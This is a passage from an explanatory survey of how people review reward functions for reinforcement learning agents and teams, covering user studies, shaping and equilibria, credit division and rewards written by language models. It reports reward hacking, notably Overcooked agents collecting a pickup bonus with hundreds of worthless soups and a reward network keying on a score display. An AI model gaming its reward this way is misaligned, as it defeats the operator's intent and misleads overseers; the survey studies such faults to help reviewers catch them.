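| 100 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Muslimani and colleagues get 0.67 for the reward in the first row because they include a fourth behaviour, a guaranteed crash, which comes last in both rankings. This adds three pairs on which the rankings agree and doubles the score, although the reward is the same.

Even a perfect score covers only the behaviours in the set. With a crash penalty of 100, a driver who crashes on one trip in 20 averages 4.5 and still ranks above the parked car. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking behaviours that differ clearly. In their test game, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated at 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and the correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories.

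### Eleven practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people who had done reinforcement learning research and tested them on Hungry Thirsty, the game for which many of Booth and colleagues' participants had designed faulty rewards. The participants watched clips of 12 runs that a "domain expert" had ranked. Each participant then judged 12 pairs of rewards, four in each of three conditions, and tried to pick the reward in each pair that better matched the expert's preferences. A choice was successful if agents trained on the chosen reward spent more time not hungry than agents trained on the other.

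| What participants saw | Successful choices |
|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% |
| The rewards and their alignment scores | 93% |
| The rewards, their scores and a chart comparing the rankings | 95% |

With only the rewards to go on, six of the 11 participants (55%) did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while three chose correctly every time. One participant wrote that it was very hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

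The published list of pairs makes the 65% look worse. In 11 of the 12 pairs, only the less successful reward gave the agent a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty. One pair, for example, was (0, 0, 10, 10) and (−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0), where the second number is for that state. Agents averaged about 50 steps without hunger under the first reward and fewer than two under the second. A participant who knew about this fault could have chosen correctly in those 11 pairs by checking whether that number was positive. The participants may have understood every number and still not foreseen what the agent would do.

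The 93% is less informative because the "expert" ranking came from a count of steps without hunger, which was also the measure of success, so the alignment score nearly gave participants the answer. A real expert might rank some runs inconsistently or care about something else. Most participants said the score improved their understanding of the rewards, but the study did not test whether they could then judge a new reward without it. They took about half as long with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

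The sample is also very small. The improvement from 65% to 93% was statistically significant, but the 55% is a rough estimate. Even if the 11 participants were a random sample of practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Four choices are also too few to judge one person. Someone who picks the better reward three times in four on average would get two or fewer right about a quarter of the time. The study is good evidence that practitioners can misread a short reward function, but it is too small to estimate how many would.

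### Showing the parts of a reward

Earlier experiments tested other ways to show people a reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game with 14 decision points. At each one, the agent had to attack one of four objects, and participants predicted which it would choose before it moved.

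The agent had learned a separate estimate of future reward for each of six categories, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. Its estimate for an action a in state s was the sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

One group saw these six estimates as bars for every possible action. A second saw heat maps showing what the agent's estimates depended on, a third saw both displays, and a fourth saw neither.

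Afterwards, the participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen the bars, with or without the heat maps, gave better descriptions than those who had not. But neither display reliably helped people predict the agent's moves. At one decision, everyone who had only the bars was wrong. At three others, the group with both displays did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people in the group with both displays said the amount of information confused them. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

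The bars did expose a fault that was almost impossible to see in the agent's play. The agent attacked friendly objects only when it had no other option, yet it expected large penalties for harming them even when it attacked an enemy. It had learned these estimates during training, when it sometimes acted at random. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars. That is a small number, but it suggests that separate reward terms can help a reviewer find problems that watching the agent would miss. The bars show the rewards the agent expects, so a reviewer still needs the reward function to check the rewards it actually gives.

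Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah planned a broader comparison in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), with separate tests of whether people understand a reward's features and the behaviour it leads to. They reported the results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Showing people the reward directly was effective whether it had few features or many, but people understood rewards with more features less well and found them more work. Seeing all or nearly all of the reward information also increased their workload. Apart from direct information, the most effective approach was to group related features into "abstractions", which also reduced workload when rewards were complex.

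*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes these abstractions as hand-crafted groupings and treats the problem as a trade-off between understanding and workload. For Simple Spread, one group might combine closeness and coverage as "reaching landmarks", and another collisions and spacing as "keeping apart". A reader would then check three numbers instead of five.

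Grouping can also hide mistakes. For "rush to landmark", the language model gave closeness a weight of 5 and coverage a weight of 0. Swapping the two weights would give the same total for "reaching landmarks", so the total doesn't show that the model favoured individual progress over teamwork. Whoever defines the groups therefore decides which mistakes a reader can see. Five numbers are few enough to show in full, but a reward with 50 terms would probably need groups that a reader can expand to see the individual weights.

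### Showing what changed

Reviewers can also watch the agents, but what they notice depends on which runs they see. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people online, who corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. Participants knew the agent's reward, a weighted sum of five features. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a different policy, and most participants watched it alongside the old one before deciding whether to accept it. The researchers had warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

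Participants rejected 42.0% of harmful updates when the two policies played on the board that the participant had just corrected, and 72.7% when they played on the board where the policies' scores differed most. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so reviewers' own ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation helped.

Solomon and colleagues used the true reward to find the most revealing board. An auditor who doubts the reward can't do the same, but could look for situations where the old and new policies behave most differently, or where two readings of an instruction favour different actions.

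*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes another approach by having the robot name the gap in its reward. Users demonstrate tasks to a robot arm on a tabletop. In one condition, the robot first names the feature it is uncertain about, such as a laptop or a person. In another, it acts on its current reward and leaves the user to spot the problem. The hypothesis is that naming the feature leads to better demonstrations, and so to a better reward. A person would then have to read only one feature at a time, but this could help only with gaps the program can detect.

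None of these experiments asked people to review a reward that a language model had written from an instruction. Such rewards may be unusually easy to misread, because a comment in the code can repeat the instruction correctly while the line below it does something else. It would be useful to plant known mistakes in plausible rewards, such as a reversed sign or a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly, and test whether reviewers find them. Some reviewers would see only the instruction, some only the weights or code, and others both, with or without sample runs. Researchers would count how many mistakes each group caught and how many correct rewards it rejected.

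### Rewards inside a neural network

All these displays rely on features that somebody has named. A neural network that learns the reward from examples has no list of named weights to read. Michaud and colleagues trained such a network for a small grid in which an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network received the true reward for every example, which should be easier to learn from than human judgements.

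Michaud and colleagues first calculated how sensitive the network's output was to each pixel. The true rule depends on where the goal was before the move and whether the agent is there afterwards, but the network's output depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. They suspected that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was, since the agent covers the goal when it arrives. They tested this with artificial pictures, and the network output nearly 1 when there was no goal anywhere and nearly 0 when the agent reached one of two goals.

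Inspection had found a serious error, but it couldn't show whether the error mattered. In a new grid with two goals, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, when the correct values were 1 and 0. Reaching a goal still earned the higher reward, and agents trained on these values did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. But if the grid had contained an object that removed all the goals, the same network would have rewarded the agent for going to that object instead.

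A reward network trained on the Atari game Seaquest had learned to use the score display. With the display removed, the network's output became much noisier, but an agent trained on that output still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues explain that ordinary inspection tools treat every change in output as equally important, even though rescaling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged and a small change that swaps the best two outcomes can alter the behaviour completely. They warn that their methods may give engineers a false sense of security because the methods aren't guaranteed to reveal a fault.

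Developers of language models use similar networks, called reward models, to score answers according to human preferences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examines the words and parts of words that these networks score highest and lowest. It reports several biases, one of which reversed when the prompt was worded negatively instead of positively, so a reviewer who tried only one wording would have missed the reversal.

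Jenner and Gleave's program can remove the shaping from a reward function before anyone inspects it. Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a shaping term uses minus the distance to the goal as its potential. The three steps then give rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 2.0, which hardly reveal the goal. Adding a shaping term with the opposite potential restores the original rewards of 0, 0 and 1.

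The program needs only the reward's outputs, so it also works on neural networks. Another version looks for the equivalent reward that changes as little as possible from one step to the next. Jenner and Gleave judged the results from plots and did not test whether other people understood the simplified rewards better. They suggest showing users several simplified versions of a reward, since no single formula captures what makes one readable.

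Running this program on Keddouri and colleagues' reward for Simple Spread could remove the entire shaping term, including the five weights. An auditor who wanted to check the translation would therefore have to read that term before running the program.

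## Reviewing a team of agents through its shaping terms

Someone who knew a single agent's whole reward function, discount factor and simulator could in principle work out its best policy. For a team, that isn't enough, because each agent's best move depends on what the others do. In Simple Spread, if two agents reliably head for the left and middle landmarks, the third should go right. If one of those two learns to go right instead, the third should change too. Unlike the mothers in ARMMAN's programme, who did not learn from the planner's reward, teammates learn from reward, so what one learns changes the problem for the others.

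Abboud and Gal (2026) point out in *ARMS* that nobody can rank one agent's trajectories without knowing how its teammates behave. So an agent's best policy depends on what its teammates do.

### What shaping preserves in a team

If every agent's policy is the best response to the others, no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, and the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria exactly as they were, even if the agents have different rewards and different potentials. The proof extends the single-agent one. Let Φᵢ be agent i's potential and Qᵢ the discounted reward that it can expect after a joint action in state s, if everyone follows the equilibrium from then on. Shaping changes it to

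Q′ᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) − Φᵢ(s)

The same amount comes off for every joint action, so an agent that had no reason to switch before the shaping still has none.

The guarantee requires each potential to depend only on the state, not on the agents' actions. The shaping term must use the same γ that the agents learn with, and the potential must be zero wherever a run ends. Earlier proofs also required the potential to stay the same during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) identifies this as a limitation and extends the guarantee to potentials that change, but Keddouri and colleagues point out that the extension doesn't cover agents that learn from a replay buffer. Lu and colleagues show that any other kind of added reward can change the equilibria in some games.

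In a related result, Abboud and Gal prove that replacing a reward altogether leaves the equilibria unchanged if the new reward ranks every trajectory as the old one did and actions have predictable results. The driving example shows why the results must be predictable. Crash penalties of 50 and 100 both rank a safe trip above parking and parking above a crash, but they lead to different choices between driving and parking when one trip in ten ends in a crash.

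### Which equilibrium the agents learn

A game can have several equilibria, and some may be much better than others. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets 4 if both choose stag and 1 if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets 3 and the one hunting stag gets −1. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, since a hunter who switched alone would drop from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 1 to −1 in the second.

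If a hunter's partner chooses stag with probability p, the hunter's average reward is 5p − 1 for stag and 2p + 1 for hare, so stag is better only when p is above 2/3. Untrained agents that choose at random average 1.5 from stag and 2 from hare, so both tend to learn to hunt hare. If the lone stag hunter loses 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 11/12. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) found that agents trained on payoffs like these rarely learned to hunt stag, and did so less often as the loss grew. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of language-model agents settled on hare in 90% of ordinary training runs.

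A potential can push the hunters toward either equilibrium. Suppose each hunter first walks to the wood, where the stags are, or to the meadow, where the hares are, and hunts on the next step. Each hunter has a potential of 2 in the wood and 0 in the meadow, and γ is 0.9. Walking to the wood earns an immediate bonus of 1.8. The hunt then ends the run and subtracts 2, or 1.8 after discounting, so the bonus and the deduction cancel and both equilibria remain.

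But hunters at the start of training learn about the bonus before they learn about the deduction, so for a while they go to the wood more often. If each goes there more than two thirds of the time when this effect wears off, stag is the better choice on the original payoffs, and they will keep hunting it. With the potential of 2 in the meadow instead, the same process would push them towards hare, and the guarantee would still hold.

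In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) demonstrated in experiments that shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Their final policies should still form an equilibrium of the original game, but shaping changes what each agent explores and therefore what all of them experience. Devlin and Kudenko cite two earlier applications in which potential-based shaping made a better equilibrium more likely. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed shaping function can also lead to a worse one, and proposes choosing the function by optimization instead. Garrido-Merchán (2026) likewise writes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this kind of shaping preserves the set of equilibria but not which one is selected.

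An operator therefore has more influence over a team than over a single agent, where a fixed potential can at most affect the choice between equally good policies. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using a potential to train a simulated football team. A model that compares images with text scored how well a picture of the pitch matched an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". The researchers say this shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged and brings the team's play closer to human common sense. Both claims can be true if the original game already had an equilibrium with those tactics. Otherwise, a valid potential could produce them only in players that hadn't finished learning.

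### Rewards that change the game

The prisoner's dilemma shows what can happen when an added reward isn't potential-based. Two players, A and B, each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. The table lists A's reward and then B's, first with these payoffs, then when each player receives the sum of both payoffs, and finally when only A receives the sum. An asterisk marks the equilibrium.

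| Choices of A and B | Own payoffs | Both receive the sum | Only A receives the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6, 6 * | 6, 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 * |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 * | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |

When both players receive the sum, cooperating earns 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán contrasts this with potential-based shaping, which can help players find an outcome that was already stable. Here the players cooperate because the reward has changed the game. The designer may want that change, but a reviewer should know about it.

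In the last column, A's reward counts both players' payoffs equally. B still does best by defecting, and A's best reply is to cooperate, which earns A nothing under the original payoffs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports the same lopsided equilibrium from a variant in which only one player received the sum. Someone who read only A's reward could not predict this equilibrium.

Sharing rewards is safer in a stag hunt because the players already agree on which equilibrium is better. If a lone stag hunter loses 10, hunting stag is the better choice only when the partner hunts stag more than 92% of the time. That threshold falls to 37.5% if both hunters receive the sum of their rewards. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) proves that changing even one agent's reward in this way can make the good equilibrium more likely. The same change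 leaves that agent open to exploitation in another game.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) raises the practical objection that reward shaping often doesn't specify where the extra rewards come from. Two cooperating prisoners earn 6 between them under the original payoffs and 12 under the shared ones. Nobody has to pay the extra 6 in a simulation, but somebody might if the agents belonged to different companies.

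### Dividing the credit

When agents share a result, the reward may also divide the credit for it. Suppose two agents earn 10 together and nothing alone. A difference reward gives each agent the team's return minus what the team would have earned without that agent, so each gets 10, for a total of 20. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined, which gives each 5. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which three agents earn 14 together but their difference rewards add up to 15. Because difference rewards may not add up to the team's result, a reviewer shouldn't read one as an agent's share of it. A difference reward can still be a good training signal, because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the agent does.

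In Keddouri and colleagues' system, all the agents receive one team reward, and the learning algorithm has to infer which agents contributed. With other algorithms, each agent learns from its own reward, and the way the reward function divides credit can determine whether the team learns to cooperate at all. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) provides strong evidence of this from Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two chefs make soup.

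In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the chefs. One of them, the supplier, has the ingredients and dishes and must pass them across to the other, the cook. Delivering a three-onion soup earns a reward of 20, which the chefs split equally. The simulator's built-in shaping adds 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, and gives each bonus to the chef who performed the action. So when the cook puts an onion in the pot, the supplier gets nothing for having passed it across.

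With this shaping, teams averaged a return of 0.4, compared with zero without any shaping. When Urgun and Gungor kept the same three bonuses but split each one equally between the chefs, the average rose to 65.6. The supplier earned 10 for every delivery in both cases, so it would have had a reason to help a cook that already knew how to deliver soup. But untrained chefs almost never complete a delivery, so the supplier had little chance to learn that helping led to reward.

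### Measuring what a reward encourages

Urgun and Gungor's main proposal is to measure such incentives and give the results to a language model, which then repairs the reward. For Overcooked, the program takes a recorded moment and simulates the next step twice. In one version, a chef does something, such as starting to cook, while its partner stays put. In the other, both stay put. The program then calculates

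d = (chef's reward for acting) − (chef's reward for staying)

It multiplies d by +1 if the action starts or collects a valid soup and by −1 if the soup is incomplete or worthless. A positive result means the reward is consistent with the recipe, and a negative result means it encourages a mistake.

For the foraging game, the program measures how the reward divides credit. Two agents have to load each piece of food together, so the program looks for the piece that both can reach soonest. It takes the farther agent's distance to each piece and uses the shortest of these as the joint distance. If one piece is 1 step from the first agent and 9 from the second, and another is 5 and 4 steps away, the joint distance is 5, from the second piece. A hand-written reward for approaching the nearest food would send the first agent toward the wrong piece. On recorded moves that took an agent closer to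 its own nearest food but the team farther from its common target, Urgun and Gungor's hand-written reward gave 0.056 on average, while the repaired reward deducted 0.010.

The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, received these measurements, revised the reward code and could test its changes in short training runs. Urgun and Gungor used a fixed rule to select the final reward by the team's return on the original task. They compared that reward with rewards the same model wrote without the measurements, rewards it wrote in a Eureka-style search, and hand-designed rewards. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five new training runs. Asymmetric Advantages is another kitchen layout, in which each chef can reach everything it needs.

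| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.70 ± 0.32 |
| Hand-written, shared credit | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.66 ± 0.22 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.74 ± 0.33 |
| Model without measurements | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.75 ± 0.21 |
| Model with measurements | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |

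The model's rewards had the highest average on all three tasks when it received the measurements, but this advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. In Forced Coordination, the 95% interval for the gain over the hand-written reward ran from −8.8 to 50.3. After twice as much training, the intervals for all three comparisons included zero. Urgun and Gungor also ran each search only once, so the five training runs show how much results vary with one finished reward, but not how much the model's rewards would vary between searches. Earlier experiments with single-agent tasks suggest that they could vary a lot. The model that received the measurements also received instructions to look for incentive problems, which may account for some of the gain.

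The step-by-step record of the repair is more informative. The built-in shaping gave a reward of 5 for picking up a soup even if nobody could sell it, and the chefs exploited this. In 150 test runs they delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion. The model's first revision penalized worthless soups. The chefs stopped making them but made no valid ones either, and the return was zero. In another version, the model also gave both chefs credit for useful ingredients and added a small penalty for holding a dish too early, and the return rose to 110.7. The selected version, which also rewarded the supplier when the cook collected a valid soup, reached 128.7. A reviewer who checked only whether the reward discouraged worthless soups would have approved the first revision, even though the chefs made no valid soups under it.

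Urgun and Gungor then changed only how the repaired reward divided credit. When the cook put an ingredient in the pot, the repaired version gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier, while the changed version gave all 6 to the cook. The average return fell by 67.7, to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per run. The researchers replayed 120,000 steps to confirm that the team's total shaping reward was the same under both versions.

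Someone who read only the weights could not have foreseen any of this. The built-in and shared versions of the hand-written reward have the same weights, 3, 3 and 5, which don't show who receives the bonuses, that only one chef can reach the onions, or which learning algorithm the team uses. The algorithm matters because one that trains on the team's total would treat the two versions as the same reward. Urgun and Gungor used only two-agent tasks and had to design the measurements separately for each game, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for a large team or an unfamiliar task.

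### Narratives for reviewers

Keddouri and colleagues built a tool to help people review what a trained team does. One component records each agent's actions, events such as covering a landmark, and the values the agent assigns to its possible actions. A second component flags important moments by applying a threshold to the gap between action values. A language model then describes the flagged moments in a short narrative. They ran the tool on 100 runs from each of their three games, which took about five minutes per game.

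| | Simple Spread | Foraging | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between action values | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.156 |
| Threshold for flagging | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Flagged moments per run | 8.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Most common type of moment | Covering a landmark | Being near food | Focusing fire on one enemy |
| Runs with a narrative | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% in the last row means only that the language model always produced some text. Keddouri and colleagues call the narratives coherent, but they don't report checking whether the statements were true or testing whether reviewers understood the team better after reading them. The figure would still be 100% if the model gave a fluent but wrong account of why an agent turned left in every run. The previous studies of explanations are a reason for caution, since people can be equally satisfied with an explanation whether or not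 it helps them.

The thresholds are 6 to 11 times the average gap, so the tool presumably selects decisions where one action looked much better than another. These decisions help show what the agent has learned most firmly. But an agent choosing between reaching a landmark and avoiding a collision might value both moves almost equally, and a reviewer interested in that trade-off would want to see those moments. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because QMIX requires an agent's values only to rank its actions correctly. A gap of 0.3 doesn't mean that the choice would change the team's reward by 0.3.

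The tool keeps the structured record next to each narrative, so somebody could check one against the other. A proper test would mark each statement in a sample of narratives as true, false or impossible to verify, and then measure whether reviewers with narratives find more planted faults than reviewers with only the recordings. Keddouri and colleagues used the best trained team for each game, but the test should also include bad teams, because reviewers most need help with teams like those that collapsed when the weights kept changing.

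### Credit and safety rules from a language model

A language model can also judge each agent's contribution directly. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave a model two successive states from one agent's point of view and asked whether that agent's action had helped the team. They used many of these answers to train a small network that scores states for each agent, and rewarded the agent for the change in its score. In one game, two agents have to press two switches to open a door. A shared reward credits both agents for each switch, so one can stand idle while the other presses both. The individual rewards penalize the idle agent's unhelpful moves as they happen. With GPT-4o as the judge, agents learned to solve this game in 250,000 steps, faster than with the shared reward or with hand-written individual rewards.

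These rewards resemble potential-based shaping but don't meet Lu and colleagues' conditions. The formula leaves out γ, and an agent that stays still gets zero even if its score has changed. In principle, an agent could stand still without penalty while a teammate's move lowered its score, then earn a reward by moving to restore it. Lin and colleagues don't report this happening, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that the original equilibria are preserved.

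The prompt also instructs the model to assume that the teammate will make the best move, because two agents can get stuck if each waits for the other to choose a switch. This assumption is sensible for training a pair together, but it may leave an agent with no credit for covering for a teammate that fails, even though an operator might well want that behavior.

Lin and colleagues also tested how wrong answers from the judge affect learning. When they flipped 30% of its answers at random, agents failed to learn the switch game from one answer per pair of states but learned useful policies from four. Repetition works here because random mistakes tend to cancel, but a judge that misinterpreted the team's goal would probably give the same wrong answer all four times.

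Safety rules call for a different approach, because the point of a rule is to change what the agents do. Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, present a system called SMALL that turns a written rule, such as an instruction to avoid collisions and blue zones, into a cost for each agent. A language model shortens the rule, and a program describes each agent's surroundings in words. A second, small language model decides whether the agent is breaking the rule. If it is, the cost depends on how closely the description matches the rule in meaning. The agents then learn to maximize

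task reward − λ × total cost

where λ sets how much the violations count. In one task with two simulated robots, SMALL cut the average violation cost from 22.4 to 5.8, while the task reward fell slightly, from 12.5 to 11.6. When the researchers replaced the rule with random numbers, the cost rose to 34.5, so the content of the rule clearly mattered. Without the yes-or-no decision about violations, the agents became so cautious that the reward fell to 5.1.

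The paper states that none of this guarantees safety. People wrote the program that describes the surroundings, so the system can't enforce a rule about anything the program leaves out. The tests covered only hazards near one agent and conflicts between agents, not rules for the whole team, such as keeping a formation. When two agents collide, each agent's description would presumably mention the other, and the rule doesn't determine which one should be penalized.

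The four systems leave a reviewer with quite different things to read.

| System | What the language model supplies | Who receives the result | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keddouri and colleagues | Five weights | The whole team | Named features and weights |
| Urgun and Gungor | Reward code with up to 12 named terms | Each agent, in shares set by the code | The code and each agent's reward from each term |
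| Lin and colleagues | Judgements of each agent's actions | Each agent | The judgements, but not the network trained on them |
| SMALL | A shortened rule and decisions about violations | Each agent | The rule, the descriptions and the decisions |

### How a review could work

A review of a team could start with a table of how much each agent receives from each term. For one correct soup in Forced Coordination, leaving out the dish bonus, it would look like this:

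| Term | Cook, built-in shaping | Supplier, built-in shaping | Cook, shared shaping | Supplier, shared shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three onions in the pot | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Picking up the soup | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Delivery | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A reviewer who saw the two zeros would ask why the supplier should pass any onions before the team has learned to deliver soup. The program can produce this table from recorded runs without more training, as long as it has saved each term separately for each agent. For a potential-based term, the table should show the reward at each step as well as the total, because most of the step rewards cancel when summed.

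The reviewer would then change one term at a time, perhaps removing it or giving the same total to a different agent. Recalculating the rewards for old runs immediately shows which moves become more or less attractive. Finding out what a team learns requires new training. With five terms and five training runs per version, removing each term in turn would take 25 runs, plus five with the reward unchanged for comparison.

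Changing one term at a time can mislead the reviewer when two terms only work together. In Urgun and Gungor's kitchen, penalizing worthless soups looked useless until the supplier also got credit for ingredients. Where the table shows that one agent depends on another's work, it would be worth changing both agents' terms together. For potential-based terms, the reviewer should also compare more than the success rate, since the most likely effect is a switch from one equilibrium to another. In Simple Spread, this could mean recording which agent goes to which landmark and which one gives way.

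Finally, the reviewer would replay runs with the policies frozen. Changing one agent's move shows how the team responds to a mistake. Replacing one agent with its counterpart from another training run shows how much the team relies on habits its members learned together. A hunter that always chooses stag does well with its usual partner but gets −1 with one that has learned to hunt hare, although both hunters learned from the same reward. The sample should include failures and random runs as well as the moments a tool flags. Any narrative should appear beside the recording so that the reviewer can correct it.

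A reward that keeps changing during training may need to be checked at several points. Abboud and Gal's system learns its shaping reward from the agents' runs. When the agents explored too little, they fell into repetitive behaviour, and the shaping reward reinforced it. Someone who inspected only the first version of the reward would have missed this problem. More exploration reduced it.

The person who gave the instruction should also watch some of these replays. Two teams can open the door equally often even if one divides the switches among its agents and the other has one agent press both. If the instruction was only to open the door, neither the reward nor the success rate shows which team that person wanted.
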